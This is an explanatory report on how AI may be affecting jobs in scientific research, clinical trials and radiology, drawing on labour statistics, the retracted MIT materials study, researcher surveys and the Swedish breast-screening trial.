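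Pay doesn't suggest a severe shortage either. Mean pay for medical scientists rose by 4 percent between May 2023 and May 2025, while consumer prices rose by almost 6 percent. But new recruits usually earn less than experienced staff, so rapid hiring could have held the mean down.

### Jobs that the statistics barely show

The survey has no separate category for battery engineers, who are counted among chemical, materials and other engineers. Regulatory affairs specialists are among the 417,070 compliance officers, a group that also includes coroners and licence examiners. A boom in applications to the FDA could double the number of regulatory specialists without visibly changing that total.

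Jobs for clinical research coordinators, who find patients for trials and book their visits, are even harder to track. Arizona State University's careers page *Clinical Research Coordinators* lists median earnings of $167,211 and a workforce of about 114,000, but those figures appear to describe natural sciences managers, the official job category that includes coordinators. Vault's *Clinical Research Coordinators* puts coordinators' average salary in 2024 at $52,840, less than a third as much.

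Official US vacancy statistics cover industries, not occupations, so the only vacancy figures for trial staff come from job advertisements. ASU lists 7,694 recent advertisements for coordinators and 2,969 for clinical research associates, who monitor trials. Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug makers, placed 3,551 of the advertisements in this field. Without earlier counts, these figures do not show whether demand is growing.

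The government expects jobs in this work to grow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts 7.5 percent growth in life, physical and social science jobs between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3.5 percent for all jobs. IntuitionLabs reports a figure of 13 percent for medical scientists. Jobs in the industry that includes battery making should grow by 25.9 percent, but that industry also makes fibre-optic cables, which data centres need.

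But these forecasts assume that technology will improve at its historical pace. The agency says it has no data on how AI will affect productivity in different industries, and that its methods probably won't give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster. It does adjust some forecasts for AI, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists computing, the arts, business administration and law as the main areas where it expects changes, not science. So the forecasts give little reason to think that testing jobs will survive better AI.

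Forecasts of job openings can also mislead, because most openings come from people leaving existing jobs. Wagedex, a website that republishes official pay and job data, reports about 2,900 openings a year for biochemists and biophysicists, of which only 430 come from growth.

### AI, interest rates and research cuts

Employment in the life sciences reached a record 2.1 million in March 2025 and then fell, according to figures from the property company CBRE that IntuitionLabs cites. In April, the unemployment rate among life, physical and social scientists nearly doubled to 3.1 percent, which was below the national rate of 4.2 percent. One month's figure for a small group of occupations can jump by chance.

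AI probably did not cause that jump, because few AI systems could carry out a long research task unaided in early 2025. The new US administration had just begun cancelling research grants, and the FDA was laying off staff.

Interest rates had also been high for two years. They matter a great deal to biotechnology companies, which may wait more than a decade for their first sale. If a drug will be worth $1 billion in 14 years, an investor who wants a return of 8 percent a year would pay about $340 million for it today, but one who wants 12 percent would pay about $205 million. Many companies had raised money during the investment boom of 2020 and 2021 and had to cut staff when they couldn't raise more.

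These causes are much harder to separate in later figures. In principle, a cancelled grant puts both the technician who grows the cells and the statistician who analyses the results out of work, while AI should first reduce the need for the statistician. But the figures count people who mostly write reports and people who mostly run experiments together as "medical scientists". The May 2025 estimates also pool answers going back to November 2022, so a sudden change would show up only gradually.

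*Bloomberg Tax's US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI (2026)* describes 18 occupations exposed to AI, with about 10 million jobs between them. Their employment fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. These figures don't settle what has happened to jobs in this work, because the largest losses were among customer service representatives and certain secretaries and salespeople, whose work has little in common with running a drug trial.

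In August 2026 the U.S. government began sorting every occupation into four levels of exposure to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* warns that a high level is not a forecast of job losses or lower pay. The ratings depend partly on what researchers thought AI could do by mid-2023. They also treat each job as a set of separate tasks, which ignores the possibility that the other tasks depend on one of them.

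### The study that MIT disowned

Economists could learn much more from a company that gave AI to some of its scientists before others. Both groups would have the same employer and budget, so differences between them would probably be due to AI.

In a much-cited paper from November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, claimed to have found such a company. He described more than 1,000 materials researchers who received an AI tool in waves. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials, and spent less time coming up with ideas and more time judging the tool's. Most of them supposedly enjoyed their work less.

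In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the veracity of the research" and wanted the paper withdrawn from public discussion. Because MIT has no confidence that the data are genuine, the paper is not evidence that AI turns scientists into checkers. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, which had reported the results, now marks each mention of them with an asterisk. Other articles still repeat the paper's numbers without a warning.

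### What research staff report

Surveys of researchers show how many use AI, but not how it affects employment. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, by Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum, cites a worldwide survey in which 58 percent of researchers used AI tools in their work in 2025, up from 37 percent the year before. Only 27 percent thought they had enough training in these tools. Among American respondents, 22 percent expected AI to improve the quality of their work.

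Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Aiken and Batalis work, uses language models to sort and translate documents. Preparing the data used to take months of writing scripts and instructions for human annotators. It now takes weeks or days, though people still choose the data and check the results. Other scientists also spend some of the time they save with AI on checking. The centre's experience is good evidence that the work has changed, but a team that finishes sooner may take on more projects rather than employ fewer people.

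**First jobs.** Official statistics don't distinguish a scientist's first job from later ones, so they can't show whether laboratories have stopped hiring beginners. The best evidence comes from other occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found from payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations had mostly kept their jobs.

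Junior statisticians and medical writers could be in a similar position, while junior laboratory scientists who spend the day working with cells or furnaces are better protected for now. Some beginners are already checking AI's ideas. Quanta Magazine reports that after José Penadés tested Google's Co-Scientist on his superbug problem, he and a colleague asked their doctoral students and postdocs to review its output. They were already in the laboratory, so this created no jobs.

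**Computing or staff.** Evidence that laboratories give up posts to pay for computing is mostly indirect. Computing costs depend on how a laboratory uses AI. A biological technician costs an employer roughly $80,000 a year, if benefits add 30 percent to the mean salary. An AI subscription at $200 a month costs $2,400 a year, so a laboratory can buy several without cutting a post. But a laboratory that trains its own models might want a server with eight advanced chips, which can cost more than $300,000, nearly as much as employing four technicians for a year.

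Funders may be choosing AI over other research before laboratories have to make that choice. Aiken and colleagues write that money is going to research that uses AI while other research is under threat. Ana Bastos, who studies the Earth's climate at Leipzig University, told Quanta Magazine that grants are easier to get for work that uses AI, and wondered what goes unfunded as a result. If she is right, scientists who don't use AI could lose their jobs even though AI can't do their work.

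### Radiology, ten years after the forecast

Radiologists are highly trained to check medical images, and AI has been reading those images for longer than it has been designing drugs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

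The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before. The official survey gives a mean of $381,530, but it leaves out partners, who own many of the practices. A recruitment website counted 7,469 open positions in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The rise in pay suggests that the shortage is real, even though recruiters benefit from talk of one.

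The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, points out that Hinton made two claims. Hinton knew a great deal about the first, which was about what AI could do with an image. The second was about how many radiologists hospitals would need, which also depends on demand, law and the rest of the job. Hinton has since explained that he was speaking only about image analysis.

Doctors who started training in radiology in 2017 began to qualify around 2022. If about 1,000 a year had followed his advice and chosen another specialty, the country would now have roughly 5,000 fewer radiologists.

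AI tools already save radiologists time, but this hasn't cut jobs, because more scans can use up the time saved. Rad AI sells software that drafts the conclusions of radiologists' reports, and its co-founder Jeff Chang says the software saves close to an hour per shift. In a ten-hour shift, that is about 10 percent of the work, so about 11 percent more scans would cancel out the saving.

The number of scans has grown by more than that. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because Americans are getting older and more of them have insurance. AI has added to the demand by making some scans cheaper and faster. Economists would expect this if demand is elastic. But ageing and insurance would have increased demand even without AI, so nobody can tell from the total how much of the growth is due to lower prices.

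Rules also protect radiologists' jobs. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and it is unclear who would be liable if an AI system missed a tumour. Radiologists also advise other doctors, and some carry out procedures. The economist Christoph Herpfer argues that when AI takes over one task, doctors spend more time on the others. AI also creates some new work because somebody has to oversee it, according to a Financial Times article that Slashdot summarises.

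Radiologists might still be needed even if AI makes fewer errors than they do. People make errors on an estimated 3 to 5 percent of diagnostic images, Knowable Magazine reports, but even an AI system with a lower error rate makes some mistakes that no radiologist would, so a radiologist can catch some of them.

Training a radiologist takes five or six years, which limits the supply, and one Texas radiologist worries that forecasts that AI will replace radiologists will scare students away. According to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?*, the number of applicants has fallen since 2023, and 97.6 percent of training places were filled in 2026, down from 98.4 percent. But hospitals offered 31 more places, so about 20 more people started training than in 2025.

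### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The strongest evidence that AI can do part of a radiologist's work comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

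Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and caused no more false alarms. The remaining cancers were found between screenings and were 12 percent less common in the AI group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Interim results from about 80,000 of the women had already shown that AI reduced the number of readings by radiologists by 44 percent, from 83,231 to 46,345. A clinic would have to screen about 1.8 times as many women to give its radiologists as much reading as before. Sweden already invites nearly all women in the relevant age group, so cheaper reading can't increase screening that much.

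The reduction in work still amounts to few jobs. If a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, the 36,886 readings that AI made unnecessary would have taken about 740 hours, less than half of one person's working year. A programme that screened a million women a year would save the work of about 11 full-time radiologists. Sweden could easily use those radiologists for other scans.

American clinics would save even less, because usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram there. The trial shows that AI can replace the second reader, but it didn't test replacing the first. That test would matter more for jobs, and in the United States it would also require a change in the payment rules.

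The example of radiology is reassuring for people whose signature the law requires, such as the physician responsible for patients in a trial. It is less relevant to chemists, medical writers and junior statisticians, because a company can usually replace them with software without permission. It is also a poor guide to what happens once AI can do the whole job, a case Herpfer excludes from his optimistic forecast.

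### Too few AI discoveries to show up in the figures

Even if AI's discoveries needed many testers, the effect would be hard to see in today's employment figures. The planned or completed Phase 3 trials of rentosertib, GB-0895 and zasocitinib, three of the best-known drugs designed with AI's help, involve about 4,900 patients. At 330 staff hours per patient, the high estimate for drug trials, that is about 950 person-years of work, or fewer than 320 full-time jobs worldwide if spread over three years.

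The official count of American medical scientists had a standard error of 1.3 percent in 2023, or about 1,800 people. Even if all 320 jobs had gone to American medical scientists, the survey could not have detected them.

A 5 percent increase in the number of medical scientists would mean about 8,600 new jobs. At the middle estimate of 58 person-years per candidate, about 150 more drugs would have to enter trials every year to create that many jobs, even if medical scientists in the United States did all the work. According to the count presented at the 2026 cancer meeting, 117 AI-enabled drugs in total had entered trials in people.
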